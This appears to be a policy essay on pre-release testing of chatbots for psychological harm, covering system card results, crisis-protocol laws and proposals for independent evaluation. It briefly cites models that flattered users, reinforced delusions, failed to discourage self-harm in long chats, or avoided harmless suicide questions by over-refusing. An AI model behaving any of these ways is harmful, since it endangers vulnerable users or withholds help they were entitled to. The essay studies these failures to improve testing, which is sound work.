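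OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* describes an emotional reliance test in which a language model judges whether the tested model produces content that violates the company's policies on unhealthy dependence. Despite its name, the test does not measure whether anyone becomes dependent.

### A regression that did not stop a release

A system card describes a developer's tests of a model and is usually published on the day of release. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the card for a ChatGPT update of August 6, 2026, is particularly informative because it reports a bad result.

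The update replaced GPT-5.5 Instant with GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna. OpenAI tested them for psychological risks in three ways. In the first, the model writes the last reply in a fixed conversation based on a difficult real one. In the second, it has a long conversation with a simulated user who tries to make it fail, and the judge scores every reply. The third applies stricter rules for users under 18. Each score is the percentage of replies that did not break OpenAI's policies.

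| | GPT-5.5 Instant (June) | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-5.6 Luna |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Fixed conversations** | | | |
| Self-harm | 93.7 | 93.4 | 93.2 |
| **Simulated users** | | | |
| Self-harm | 96.7 | 90.1 | 91.1 |
| Mental health | 99.1 | 98.1 | 97.7 |
| Emotional reliance | 98.9 | 96.1 | 96.5 |
| **Under-18 rules** | | | |
| Self-harm | 97.7 | 98.7 | 97.7 |
| Emotional reliance | 93.7 | 92.1 | 92.7 |
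| Eating disorders | 63.5 | 80.8 | 81.0 |

In tests with fixed conversations, the new models handled self-harm almost exactly as well as the old one. In tests with simulated users, the share of Sol's replies that broke the rules rose from 3.3% to 9.9%. A company that used only fixed conversations would have missed this increase, which is some of the clearest evidence so far that testing with long, reactive conversations is worth the extra effort.

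OpenAI released the models anyway. It acknowledged that the decline was statistically significant but said it had seen no increase in undesirable replies during "online experimentation", meaning tests with real users. It promised to keep monitoring and to investigate why the two kinds of test gave different results.

This resembles the decision of April 2025, when good results from users also outweighed a warning. But the A/B test in 2025 measured whether people liked the model, while in 2026 the company counted bad replies, which is much closer to what it needed to know.

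The mental health results do not include the size of that count, which determines whether it should reassure anyone. Williams and colleagues found unsafe replies about self-harm in about 5 of every 100,000 GPT-5.2 replies. A company would need about 157,000 replies from each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a tripling of that rate, and about 1.6 million from each to have the same chance of detecting a 50% increase. OpenAI has easily enough traffic for either, so it could resolve the question by publishing the number.

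Sol's rule-breaking replies on emotional reliance rose from 1.1% to 3.9%, a change that deserves more attention than it got. OpenAI called the models "largely comparable" because only the self-harm decline was statistically significant. A rise from 1.1% to 3.9% would normally be significant with about 240 independent replies per model, so the test was probably equivalent to a smaller sample than that. The under-18 tests may have had the same problem. The card reports no significant differences in them. If that includes eating disorders, the test was very small, because about 50 independent conversations would have been enough to make the jump from 63.5% to 80.8% significant.

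A finding of "no significant difference" is a weak basis for releasing a model, because it is easier to get with a smaller test. A non-inferiority test removes the incentive to run small tests, since a developer with too little data can't rule out a decline larger than the margin and so fails.

The update is also relevant to the dispute over ChatGPT for Teens. Common Sense Media found fewer hotline referrals in its second round of tests than in its first, but OpenAI had changed the models between the two rounds, or possibly during the first. The new models may have caused the decline, and the teen features might even have made the decline smaller.

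### What the scores leave out

OpenAI runs its fixed conversations on the model without ChatGPT's safeguards, so that the model has to behave well by itself. This is a sensible precaution, but the score does not measure how the full product behaves. OpenAI has also begun to test some of the safeguards. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes tests with "safety context", a system that combines warning signs from several conversations. These tests use cases where no single message reveals what the user intends, much like the eating disorder cases that Mpathic's clinicians wrote.

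The cards refer to a "safety bar" that a model's behaviour should meet, but they give no number for it in the mental health results. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether 90.1% was a pass, a narrow failure that the company excused, or a result on a test that could not have stopped the launch.

Progress is also difficult to follow from one card to the next. OpenAI says that its policies, judges and test conversations change over time, so readers should generally not compare scores from different cards. Each card instead compares the new model with recent ones. GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, improved on GPT-5.6 Sol in all three tests with simulated users. But Sol had declined on at least one of them, so this does not by itself mean that Astra handles self-harm as well as GPT-5.5 did in June. Including the same older model in every card would solve this problem.

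A model can also score well on tests of rule-breaking by refusing to answer. Two later OpenAI system cards from October, *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) and *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), partly address this by including MentalHealthBench, a second, broader kind of test. A model that refused to talk about a difficult relationship should do badly on it.

### Fixing a model with instructions

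Anthropic, which makes Claude, also tests how its models treat vulnerable users. In December 2025, Anthropic's *Protecting well-being of users* reported results for single requests that its researchers had written about suicide and self-harm. Where the risk was clear, its three newest models responded appropriately 98.6% to 99.3% of the time. They refused harmless requests, such as questions about research on suicide prevention, less than 0.1% of the time. Reporting both numbers is good practice because a company could improve either one at the expense of the other.

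Scores this close to 100% make it hard to distinguish one model from the next. They are also weak evidence of how a model behaves in long conversations, which Anthropic tests separately.

In 2026 Anthropic found "some regressions" in how Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 responded to people discussing suicide and self-harm, according to the models' system card. Anthropic largely addressed them by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions that its own app, claude.ai, gives the model before each conversation.

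This is a quick and reasonable fix for people who use the app. But another company that builds a companion chatbot on the same model writes its own system prompt, so it would not automatically get the fix. Its users might be at higher risk than Anthropic's. A developer that fixes a problem this way should tell its business customers exactly what it changed, and they should rerun their own tests.

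The card for the next version, Mythos 5.1, reports that the model did about as well as Mythos 5 in conversations with several turns, but gave undesirable replies to single harmful requests somewhat more often than recent Claude models. The single-request tests covered other kinds of misuse as well as users' wellbeing. Anthropic also tested the model on claude.ai and found that the safety instructions helped. Testing both the bare model and the app is better than testing either alone, because the difference in results shows how much of the safety depends on the instructions.

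The comparison with Mythos 5 is less reassuring than it sounds, because Mythos 5's own performance had declined in conversations about suicide. The card for Claude Opus 5 likewise reports that it performs comparably to its predecessor, Opus 4.8, on users' wellbeing and several other subjects (Anthropic). Small declines could add up unnoticed over a series of models that are each rated comparable to the last.

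Two companies can't represent the whole industry, especially not the companies that make AI companions. Anthropic states in its published protocol on suicide risk that Claude is not meant to diagnose or treat anyone. A companion company could truthfully say the same of a product designed to be the user's closest friend. Such a company therefore needs more evidence about attachment than a general-purpose developer does, and policies about disallowed content will not provide that evidence.

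Independent testing can correct some of these weaknesses. Transluce published a template of the legal agreements it had signed with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, so readers can check how much control the companies had over the evaluation. This matters when the evaluator depends on them for access. But the evaluation came out on August 31, 2026, after the models it covered had been released, so it was too late to delay them and could only inform the next release.

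### Laws that require a crisis protocol

Legislators have mostly regulated what a chatbot does once people are using it. They have kept revising the rules, and the provisions below are described as first enacted or proposed, so they need checking against the current texts.

New York's law on AI companions, Article 47 of its General Business Law, took effect on November 5, 2025. It applies to systems that simulate a continuing human relationship, for example by remembering earlier conversations and asking unprompted questions about the user's feelings. The operator must make reasonable efforts to detect suicidal thoughts and self-harm, and must refer the user to a crisis service. It must also tell users that they are not talking to a human, at the start of a conversation and at least every three hours after that. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day.

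California's SB 243, which has applied since January 1, 2026, defines a companion chatbot as one that gives human-like responses, can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship over several conversations. The law exempts bots that companies use only for purposes such as customer service. A general-purpose assistant with a memory could plausibly fall within the definition, even if its developer doesn't call it a companion.

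Under SB 243, an operator may not let a companion chatbot talk to users without a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm. The protocol must include referring people at risk to crisis services, and the operator must publish details of it. If the operator knows that a user is a minor, it must also remind them every three hours to take a break.

Neither law requires the operator to show before release that its protocol works. Nepal and colleagues found that chatbots already handle crisis referrals well, at least in their first reply.

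From July 1, 2027, California operators must send the state's Office of Suicide Prevention an annual report that includes how many times they referred users to a crisis service. That number will be almost impossible to interpret, because it could rise if the chatbot got better at recognising danger, if more people were in danger, or if the company gained users. To judge the referral protocol, the office would also need to know how many conversations called for a referral and how many of those got one.

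An earlier version of SB 243 would have required regular third-party audits, but the legislature removed that requirement before passing the bill. Another California law, SB 53, requires the largest AI developers to publish how they assess catastrophic risks. It defines these as risks that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident, so harm to a thousand chatbot users in separate incidents would not count.

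### Utah's incentive to test

Utah's HB 452, in force since May 2025, comes closer to requiring a psychological test before release. It covers mental health chatbots, including those that a reasonable person would believe can provide therapy. A company accused of practising therapy without a licence can defend itself by showing that it had filed a written safety policy with the state and followed it. The policy must describe how the company tests the chatbot before release and regularly afterwards to ensure that its output poses no greater risk than therapy with a licensed therapist.

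This is in effect a non-inferiority test against a human therapist, which is an ambitious standard. Taken literally, it would require a trial that randomly assigned people to the chatbot or a therapist and counted how many in each group got worse. If therapy made 5% of patients clearly worse and the test allowed the chatbot's rate to be at most two percentage points higher, the trial would need about 1,860 people per group. None of the therapy chatbot trials described in the previous section was nearly that large.

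The law does not specify how a company should measure the risk, so most will probably rely on clinicians' ratings of transcripts. Testing is also only part of a defence. A company that doesn't expect to be accused of practising therapy has little reason to prepare a defence.

### Europe and China

The EU AI Act requires evaluation before release, but mainly for dangers other than psychological harm. Since August 2025, developers of the most capable general-purpose models have had to evaluate them for "systemic" risks and report serious incidents. A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, explains how to comply. Developers who sign it agree to assess each new model before putting it on the market and to decide in advance how much risk they will accept.

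The code names four risks that every signatory must assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over AI; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Harmful manipulation here means distorting the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or powerful decision-makers, so it would not cover a chatbot that gradually became one lonely man's only friend. Developers must also consider whether a model poses other systemic risks, such as risks to public health. A company could reasonably include widespread dependence among these, but it could also comply with the code without ever testing for dependence.

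Two other parts of the Act apply to chatbots more directly. Since February 2025, it has banned AI systems that use manipulative techniques, or exploit vulnerabilities due to age or disability, in ways likely to cause significant harm. From August 2026, under the original timetable, it also requires chatbots to disclose that they are AI. The ban gives companies a reason to look for manipulation but does not prescribe a test.

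China's draft rules are the most specific to psychological effects. In December 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China published draft measures for human-like interactive AI services, which cover products that imitate a personality and engage users emotionally. Under the draft, providers would have to assess users' emotions and degree of dependence, and step in when either became extreme. If a user spoke explicitly of suicide, a human would have to take over the conversation. After two hours of continuous use, the service would have to suggest a break.

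The draft would also require a security assessment when a provider launched such a service, made major changes to it, or reached a million registered users or 100,000 monthly users. New features could therefore trigger a review, and evidence from trials suggests that they change the risk most. The assessment would examine the provider's safeguards, including how it identifies high-risk users and responds to them, but not whether users become lonelier or more dependent. Any final version may differ.

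The draft also has drawbacks that the American laws mostly avoid. A company has to monitor every conversation to judge every user's emotional state, and people who know this may stop mentioning suicidal thoughts. Having a human take over a conversation could save a life, but it could also frighten someone who chose a chatbot because no human was listening.

| Law | Psychological testing before release | Crisis protocol | Disclosure that it is AI | Reports to government |
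|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York, Article 47 | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| California, SB 243 | No | Yes, published | If users could be misled, and to known minors | Annual, from July 2027 |
| Utah, HB 452 | As part of a legal defence | As part of the same defence | Yes | Policy filed to obtain the defence |
| EU AI Act and code | Only if the developer identifies a systemic risk | No | Yes | Serious incidents, for the most capable models |
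| China, draft of December 2025 | Security assessment at launch | Yes, with human takeover | Yes | Security assessment |

Lawsuits may influence testing as much as any of these rules. SB 243 lets people injured by a violation sue for at least $1,000 per violation. A company could use good test records to show a court that it took its protocol seriously, but the same records could also show that it knew about a problem and released the model anyway. Plaintiffs could easily cite a published decline in the model's performance on self-harm tests, for example. Unless the law requires every company to test and publish the results, the companies that disclose the most may face the greatest legal risk.

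## What would a realistic minimum requirement contain?

The law mostly lets developers choose their own psychological tests, so the most detailed ideas for a minimum requirement have come from researchers and professional bodies. *Mindbench.ai* (Dwyer, Flathers and colleagues, 2025) counts at least 60 frameworks for evaluating or regulating AI and concludes that none gives people information they can act on today.

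### What others have proposed

Dwyer and colleagues' alternative is MindBench.ai, a public platform designed in partnership with the National Alliance on Mental Illness, an American organisation for patients and families. It includes 107 factual questions about each product, such as how the product handles memory of earlier conversations, all answered with a number or a yes or no. It also has models rate replies that experts have already rated from −3 to +3. In one item, a client has thoughts too terrible to tell anyone. On average, the experts rated the reply "You can tell me. I'm a professional" −2.14, and a reply that reflects the client's fear of shocking people +2.14. A model that matches these ratings can recognise a good reply but may not write one. In DistressBench, chatbots often recognised a crisis but still left out a step that clinicians wanted.

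Parks, Travers and colleagues (2025), in *Is This Chatbot Safe and Evidence-Based?*, want chatbots for general mental health support to be ethical, safe, accessible, grounded in evidence and good at coaching conversations. They all work for Unmind, which makes such a chatbot. They recommend simulated conversations with many turns, automated judges that developers have checked against human experts, and ratings of conversations by patients. One patient told them that chatbots had helped only because the patient knew a lot about therapy, and that the average consumer might not know what to ask for. Their advice on method is sound, but "be ethical" is too broad to serve as a pass-or-fail requirement.

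The American Psychological Association's *APA Health Advisory on the Use of Generative AI Chatbots* (2025) goes further, recommending independent pre-release audits of every AI model intended for wellness or mental health support. It also urges lawmakers to require independent pre-release testing of any AI system that minors can use. Teenagers can use almost every general-purpose assistant, so the second recommendation covers far more products than the first. For research, the advisory calls for randomised trials with long follow-up and better comparisons than a waitlist. The American Psychiatric Association (2025) likewise told the FDA that the field needs larger controlled studies with standard measures.

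The psychologists' association also runs a voluntary badge programme, in which products can earn bronze, silver or gold (Spichak, 2026, *Evaluating the Evidence Base for New Mental Health Tech With APA Labs*). The programme's managing director, Tanya Carlson, believes that no applicant has ended up without a badge, because companies fixed the gaps reviewers found. This is a good way to improve products, but a minimum requirement also has to stop products whose makers can't or won't fix them, and there is no known case of the programme doing that.

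AEF-1, a standard for independent evaluators, sets conditions for the people doing the testing, such as access and freedom from conflicts of interest, but none for the chatbot.

These proposals all call for clinical experts to help design the tests and for developers to be open about the results. They differ on whether outsiders must do the testing and whether good replies are enough without evidence about users. Neither Parks and colleagues nor the American Psychological Association specifies a passing score for chatbots.

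### What every release needs

The graded minimum below is inferred from what existing tests have caught and missed, and its costs are rough estimates. No regulator or professional body has adopted it.

A "release" here means any change to the model, its standing instructions, its safety filters or its memory. *Contextualizing Clinical Benchmarks*, by Flathers, Dwyer and colleagues, gives an example of why the definition must be broad: Tessa, a chatbot for people with eating disorders. Tessa originally followed fixed rules. An upgrade then added generative AI, allegedly without the knowledge of Tessa's researchers, and the chatbot began giving users diet content. Its earlier safety record no longer applied, even though its name and purpose were the same.

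| What the developer does | Rough cost | What a failure should trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Writes a list of harms, with a pass mark for each | Three people for a week, then a day per release | If testers find a new harm, add it and test for it before release |
| Tests the finished product in conversations with many turns | $7,000 and a few days | Fix the fault and repeat all the tests |
| States the highest failure rate that the results allow | A few hours | If it is above the pass mark, run more conversations |
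| Compares the new version with the last one and a fixed older one | Another $14,000 | Keep the last version in use |
| Has clinicians read a sample and reports how often they agree | $15,000 and a week | Correct the automated judge and rescore everything |
| Checks for excessive refusals | Under $1,000 | Treat it like any other failure |

Including staff time, this would take perhaps $50,000 and three weeks. The cost of the conversations is based on 6,200 conversations for each version, as in the earlier non-inferiority example, at VERA-MH's price.

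The list comes first because the sycophantic GPT-4o update passed every test OpenAI had, none of which measured sycophancy. The conversations need many turns because GPT-5.6 Sol's decline on self-harm appeared with simulated users but not in fixed conversations. They also need to be run on the finished product because Kirgis and colleagues found large differences between ChatGPT's app and its developer interface.

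Stating the highest plausible failure rate keeps a company from passing just because its test was small, and comparing each new version with the same older one guards against small declines that add up.

For the clinical review, the developer could have three clinicians read each of 200 conversations, 100 that the automated judge passed and 100 that it failed. At ten minutes per reading, that is 100 hours of work. If the clinicians find nothing wrong in the 100 passed conversations, up to 3% of all passed conversations could still contain a failure. The review can therefore show that a judge is bad, but not that it is excellent. If the clinicians hardly agree about some type of reply, the developer shouldn't base a release decision on the score for that type until they have settled what a good reply is.

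The refusal check needs harmless questions that resemble dangerous ones. Without this check, a developer could meet every other requirement by making its chatbot avoid the subject, as Ash usually did even with harmless questions about suicide.

A company may sometimes have a good reason to release a version that fails. It could still do so under this minimum, as OpenAI did with Sol, but it would have to publish the numbers behind that decision.

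### What some products need in addition

| Product or change | Additional evidence | Rough time and cost | If it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| New memory, voice or persona | Tests of long conversations, then a randomised staged release | Three months, $150,000 | Stop expanding, and change or remove the feature |
| Companion chatbot, or product for minors | Outcome study before general release | Six months, $500,000 | No general release to that group |
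| Product that claims to treat a condition | Controlled clinical trial | A year or more, over $1 million | Drop the claim, or the product if it did harm |

Memory, voice and persona deserve extra tests because they can change how often people use a chatbot and how attached they become, even if each reply is harmless. For example, an engaging voice kept people talking to ChatGPT for longer in the trial by Fang and colleagues. Long conversations also need testing because GPT-5.4 more often failed to discourage self-harm after several hundred messages.

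A test conversation ten times as long costs at least ten times as much, and up to a hundred times as much if the model reprocesses the whole conversation before each reply. Two hundred conversations of 300 turns would therefore cost about $2,200 to $22,000. This is still much less than the staged release, where most of the money is spent on surveying people.

The staged release should include only adults. It still exposes some of them to the feature before the developer knows how it affects people. This is justified because earlier tests have removed the obvious faults and the alternative is to give everyone the feature at once. The developer needs to set stopping rules in advance, defining what result would end the release, because a popular feature will be hard to withdraw later.

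Companions need an outcome study because they sell emotional attachment. Products for minors need one because most existing trials excluded adolescents. A margin of 0.1 standard deviations requires 1,570 people per group, so participant payments alone would be about $314,000 for two groups at the $100 per person that Fang and colleagues paid. A company with no earlier version could compare its companion with another daily activity, as Guingrich and Graziano did with word games. The study should measure loneliness, dependence and time with other people, and include people who are already lonely.

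A general-purpose assistant that is open to teenagers should meet the same requirement for the version they use. Repeating the study for every update would be impractical, so the developer could instead repeat it when adding a feature that changes the user's relationship with the assistant.

A company that claims its product treats depression has to show that the product is both effective and safe. The trial needs a demanding comparison, such as ordinary ChatGPT, which ChatMind did not clearly outperform. The American Psychological Association accepts untreated control groups in some circumstances, but wants later trials to compare products with treatments that already have good evidence. If the trial finds no benefit and no harm, the company could still offer the product without claiming that it treats depression, provided it meets the requirements for a companion or an ordinary assistant.

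### A worked example: adding memory to an assistant

Suppose a general-purpose assistant with 50 million users starts every conversation afresh, and its developer wants it to keep notes about each user. This change isn't obviously harmful, but Google DeepMind's five-day study of personalisation was too short to rule out harm.

The developer's list of harms includes treating an earlier delusion as fact, making users more dependent, and bringing up a bereavement at a bad moment. It also includes ignoring an earlier warning sign, because memory should make some conversations safer.

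Each simulated user then has ten conversations with the assistant, as if over several months. In the second, one user says her neighbours are filming her. In the tenth, she asks which curtains a camera can't see through. Without memory, the assistant has only an ordinary question about curtains to go on, whereas with memory it could ask how she has been or help her look for the cameras.

The developer has decided that memory must not increase the share of users whose delusions the assistant treats as fact by more than two percentage points. It tests the assistant on 300 simulated users with memory turned on and 300 with it turned off, and finds shares of 7% and 4%. The 95% confidence interval for the increase runs from about −0.6 to 6.6 points. The increase is not statistically significant, but memory still fails because the interval includes increases of more than two points.

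Clinicians read the failures and notice that the assistant had saved "her neighbours are filming her" as a fact. The developer changes the notes to record such claims as things the user said, and repeats the test with 1,500 simulated users in each group. The failure rate is now 4% in both groups, and the interval for the difference runs from −1.4 to 1.4 percentage points, so the memory feature passes. The two rounds cost about $40,000. The developer also checks that someone who mentioned suicidal thoughts in January can ask for a picnic recipe in June without getting a crisis number.

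The next step is a staged release. The developer tells users that it is running a trial, then randomly gives memory to 52,000 consenting adults and follows 52,000 others without it for eight weeks. If 5% of each group answers the final survey, each group has 2,600 responses.

That is more than the usual 1,570 because memory has to pass on four outcomes: loneliness, dependence, sleep and time with other people. With 1,570 answers per group, a harmless feature has an 80% chance of passing on each outcome, but only a 41% chance of passing on all four if the outcomes are independent. With 2,600 answers per group, the chance of passing on all four is about 81%.

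Under the stopping rules, the developer switches memory off if the rate of replies that reinforce delusions clearly rises above the agreed limit. A clinician from outside the company reads every report of serious harm and can pause the trial.

Suppose neither happens. After eight weeks, people with the memory feature are 0.02 standard deviations lonelier, with an interval from −0.03 to 0.07, which is within the margin of 0.1. The results for sleep and time with other people also pass. But dependence is 0.07 standard deviations higher, and its interval, from 0.02 to 0.12, extends past the margin. The feature therefore fails, and the developer can't give it to everyone yet.

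The developer might limit the notes to practical facts, such as allergies and current projects, and run the trial again. This is close to the American Psychological Association's advice to limit memory so that it doesn't create the illusion of a continuous relationship. But the notes might then also leave out the neighbours and the cameras. A separate record of warning signs, which the assistant never mentions in small talk, could keep most of the benefit, but users would need to know about it.

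Removing memory could also upset some of the 52,000 people who have had it for two months. Companies have handled such losses badly. While Common Sense Media was testing mental health apps, Earkick and Youper disappeared from app stores without notice, leaving more than 3 million users without support. The developer should tell participants at the start that memory may end and let them keep a copy of their notes.

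### Who should run the tests

Developers are best placed to run the tests that every release needs, because they have the complete product weeks before anyone else. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) points out that outside evaluators often get limited access and very little time. But a company that writes, runs and grades its own tests can choose ones it expects to pass. An independent evaluator should therefore run a second set of conversations that the developer has never seen, and regrade a sample of the developer's own. Independent investigators should run the outcome studies of AI companions, whose makers may earn more when users become attached.

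Stanford HAI and researchers from other universities have asked regulators to require chatbot developers to provide an interface for outside testing. The interface would help only if it included the app's memory, instructions and filters.

AEF-1 shows what independence could mean in practice. According to SecureBio, which helped write the standard and tests AI models for biological risks, evaluators choose their own methods, disclose who paid them, and never accept payment that depends on the result. SecureBio lets developers remove confidential business information from its reports but not unfavourable findings. Transluce has already used the standard in psychological testing, publishing an AEF-1 disclosure with its mental health evaluation.

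The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, goes further than the Forum's AEF-1. It calls on all leading AI companies to let several outside organisations, each with different expertise, work inside them and say where they disagree. For psychological effects, at least one of these organisations should employ clinicians.

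In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) argues that AEF-1 has serious loopholes. Its employment check misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers. In a hypothetical example, a man evaluates a company his sister co-founded, and during the evaluation she offers him a job at four times his salary. Even without an offer, he might write a more favorable report so that the company invites him back.

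Disclosure alone won't solve that last problem, because there are few large AI companies to evaluate. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) suggests rotating evaluators so that they are less likely to grow too close to one company. It would help even more if companies could not choose their evaluators. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) reports that Brundage, of the auditing organisation AVERI, suggested that "auditees can pay but not select".

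Someone else would then have to manage the money. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes a common fund that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, would help to start. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* proposes a clearinghouse that would accredit and fund evaluators. The clearinghouse is the better choice if the industry doesn't control it, because companies running the common fund could favour lenient evaluators.

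Testing for psychological harm could still get little of the money. Kalkar and colleagues find that American laws and bills on independent evaluation focus mainly on catastrophic risks.

### What they should publish

*Audit Cards* (2025) offers a template for reporting an evaluation. The template covers who the evaluators were, what they tested and how, what access and resources they had, how they dealt with conflicts of interest, and who reviewed the work.

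A psychological evaluation should also report the pass marks and when the developer set them. It should give the number of conversations and failures, the highest failure rate consistent with the results, the rate of needless refusals, and how often clinicians agreed. Studies with people should report how many participants dropped out of each group. If the developer released a version that had failed, the report should explain the decision to release it.

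Some material should stay private, including users' conversations and the hidden tests. ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a Canadian government page, supports withholding details whose release would make an evaluation less valid. Kalkar and colleagues suggest giving the full report to the company and an oversight body, and a shorter statement to the public. They would also let evaluators report too little evidence to judge, so that a company couldn't pass by withholding information. That finding should count as a failure until the company provides the missing evidence.

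### Objections to a required minimum

**Tests give false assurance.** The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* warns that a poorly designed assessment system could "do more to protect AI companies than people". A chatbot might pass every test and still harm someone, and its maker could then cite the pass in court. The best protection is a narrow pass that applies to one version of the chatbot and lists the harms that weren't tested. The pass also shouldn't protect the company from lawsuits over those harms.

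**Developers will train to the test.** They already do to some extent. OpenAI, for example, used the same guides to train GPT-5 and to measure its progress. SecureBio keeps some of its tests entirely private and compares models' scores on these with their scores on the others. A model that does much better on the tests its developer has seen has probably learned those tests. SecureBio also reports only summary scores, so that developers can't work on individual questions. These precautions won't catch problems that both the public and private tests miss, so evaluators need to keep adding cases from real incidents.

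One objection to required testing is that delay withholds benefits. One patient told Parks and colleagues that the alternative to AI therapy was "to receive nothing". But people can usually keep using the old version while the developer tests the new one, so they lose only the improvement. The objection is much stronger when the improvement is a safety fix. For example, it would have been wrong to hold back OpenAI's October 2025 update for three weeks so that clinicians could finish their review. A developer should be able to release an urgent fix after the automated tests and complete the rest of the testing within a month.

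A start-up with two employees could struggle to find $50,000 for testing, and few could afford $500,000. Companies that build on another developer's model could reuse some of its results, but they would have to test their own persona and instructions. Small companies could also share test personas, questionnaires and a panel of clinicians. An outcome study could wait until a companion chatbot reached, say, 100,000 users, since a smaller company may not have enough users to study. The basic tests shouldn't wait, because a small company's chatbot can be as dangerous to the person using it as a large company's.

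Monitoring after release tells developers more than earlier testing can about rare harms and about uses of a chatbot that no tester imagined. The American Psychological Association recommends that people regularly audit a representative sample of conversations, and developers should do so. But monitoring finds a fault only after users have met it, so it makes little sense to skip a $7,000 test that would find the fault before a million people encounter it.

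### The case for accepting only outcome trials

Critics could reasonably reject most of this minimum because it lets ordinary releases pass without evidence of how they affect people. Nobody has shown that users fare better with chatbots that score better on these tests, so every pass mark is partly a guess. Some harms may not appear in a chatbot's replies, as the trial by Zhao and colleagues suggests.

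Cost is a poor reason for the largest companies to skip a $500,000 study, which comes to half a cent per user for a product with 100 million users. If regulators accept cheap tests instead, companies have little reason to find out whether those tests predict psychological effects on users.

This is a strong argument for more outcome trials, but they wouldn't be adequate on their own either. At average rates, a four-week trial with 1,570 people in each group has about a 3% chance of including a suicide, and it would include few people who were becoming psychotic. Simulated conversations can show within days that a model encourages delusions, and a developer shouldn't have to wait for a trial before fixing the problem. Requiring a trial for every update would also delay safety fixes.

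A fair compromise would require the largest developers to run at least one outcome trial a year, comparing two versions with clearly different behaviour scores. If the better-scoring version repeatedly proved no better for its users, regulators should stop accepting those scores as evidence of safety.
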